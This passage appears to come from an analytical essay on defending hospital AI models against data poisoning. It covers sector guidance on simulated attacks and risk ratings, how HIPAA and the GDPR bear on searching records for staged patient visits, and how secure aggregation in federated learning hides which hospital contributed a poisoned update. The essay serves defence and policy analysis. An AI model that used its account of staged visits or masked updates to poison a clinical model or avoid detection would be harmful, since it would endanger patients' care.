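The most detailed advice on attacks is voluntary. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Previews for A.I. Cybersecurity Guidance* (2025) announced a series of documents in November, with plans for recovering compromised models and keeping verifiable backups. The council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) followed in April and covers products from outside suppliers, but not AI that a hospital develops itself. The governance guide, dated May 2026, fills much of that gap. It advises hospitals that fine-tune models to document the origin of their data, check how much the model memorizes and remove duplicates.

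The governance guide also recommends simulated attacks before first use, after major updates and at least once a year, but only for systems with high or critical risk. The April guide rates decision support as medium risk if clinicians make the final decisions, and automated drug-dosing recommendations as high risk. The constructed hospital's model could fit either description, because it recommends doses but clinicians make the final decisions. If they usually accept its recommendations, a medium rating would exempt it from tests it needs. The guide lets hospitals with few resources rely on suppliers' test reports, but these can't reveal a fault that the hospital later introduces with its own records.

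Some hospitals may get government help. As Tamang notes, a US executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to make cybersecurity tools more accessible to critical services, including rural hospitals, though it doesn't mention data poisoning.

### Does privacy law hinder the detection of poisoning?

Abtahi argues that privacy law can make staged patient visits harder to detect. To notice the pattern, a hospital would have to compare many patients' records. Privacy law restricts that comparison unless the hospital has a good reason, which it might find only by making the comparison. Abtahi adds that most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules, but concedes that HIPAA and the GDPR both permit such processing and describes the obstacles as operational rather than insurmountable legal barriers.

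Within one hospital, the concession is more convincing than the argument, because HIPAA allows a hospital to use its own records for "health care operations" without patients' permission. These operations include quality improvement, auditing and fraud detection. Abtahi lists ethics-board approval as a condition, but that applies to research, not to routine audits. The hospital must use only the information the audit needs. For the 100 false painkiller answers, it could start with the editing history, which is mostly about staff, and open patients' notes only where the history looks suspicious.

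Under the GDPR, a hospital needs a general legal ground to process personal data and a further one for health data. Security can be a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Public hospitals usually can't rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks, but they can rely on a legal obligation, such as the duty to keep data secure, or on their public task. For health data, the likely grounds are managing health services and ensuring the quality and safety of care, which often depend on national law. Staff privacy rights also limit how closely a hospital may monitor an account such as the pharmacist's.

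Abtahi also cites the GDPR's restrictions on decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. If software flags a visit as possibly staged and a reviewer leaves it out of the training data, the patient's care doesn't change. This also avoids much of the conflict with anti-discrimination law that Abtahi describes, since the hospital never has to refuse anyone treatment. The staged visits all take place within one health system, so that system may already hold the records it would need to compare.

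Cooperation between separate institutions is harder. HIPAA generally lets one hospital disclose identifiable records for another's quality or fraud checks only if both have treated the patient. Two hospitals can share data without names under an agreement, but they may then be unable to tell that the same person visited both. A 2026 EU regulation extended a special permission to use sensitive data for finding and correcting bias in AI. The permission might cover a search for poisoned advice that harms one ethnic group, but it forbids passing the data to other parties.

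Privacy techniques can create a stronger obstacle than the law. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model by exchanging changes to its weights instead of patient records. Those changes can themselves reveal patient data, so the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends differential privacy or secure aggregation when patient information is involved. With secure aggregation, each hospital i adds a random mask rᵢ to its change uᵢ, and the masks sum to zero:

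Σᵢ (uᵢ + rᵢ) = Σᵢ uᵢ

The coordinator sees only the total of the hospitals' changes, so it can't inspect any one hospital's change for signs of poisoning. The participants can still test the combined model on their own trusted cases, as the guide advises. If the model fails, they will know something is wrong but not which hospital caused it. They could agree in advance on conditions for unmasking individual changes, which would reduce privacy somewhat, or retrain with one hospital left out at a time, which takes much more computing.
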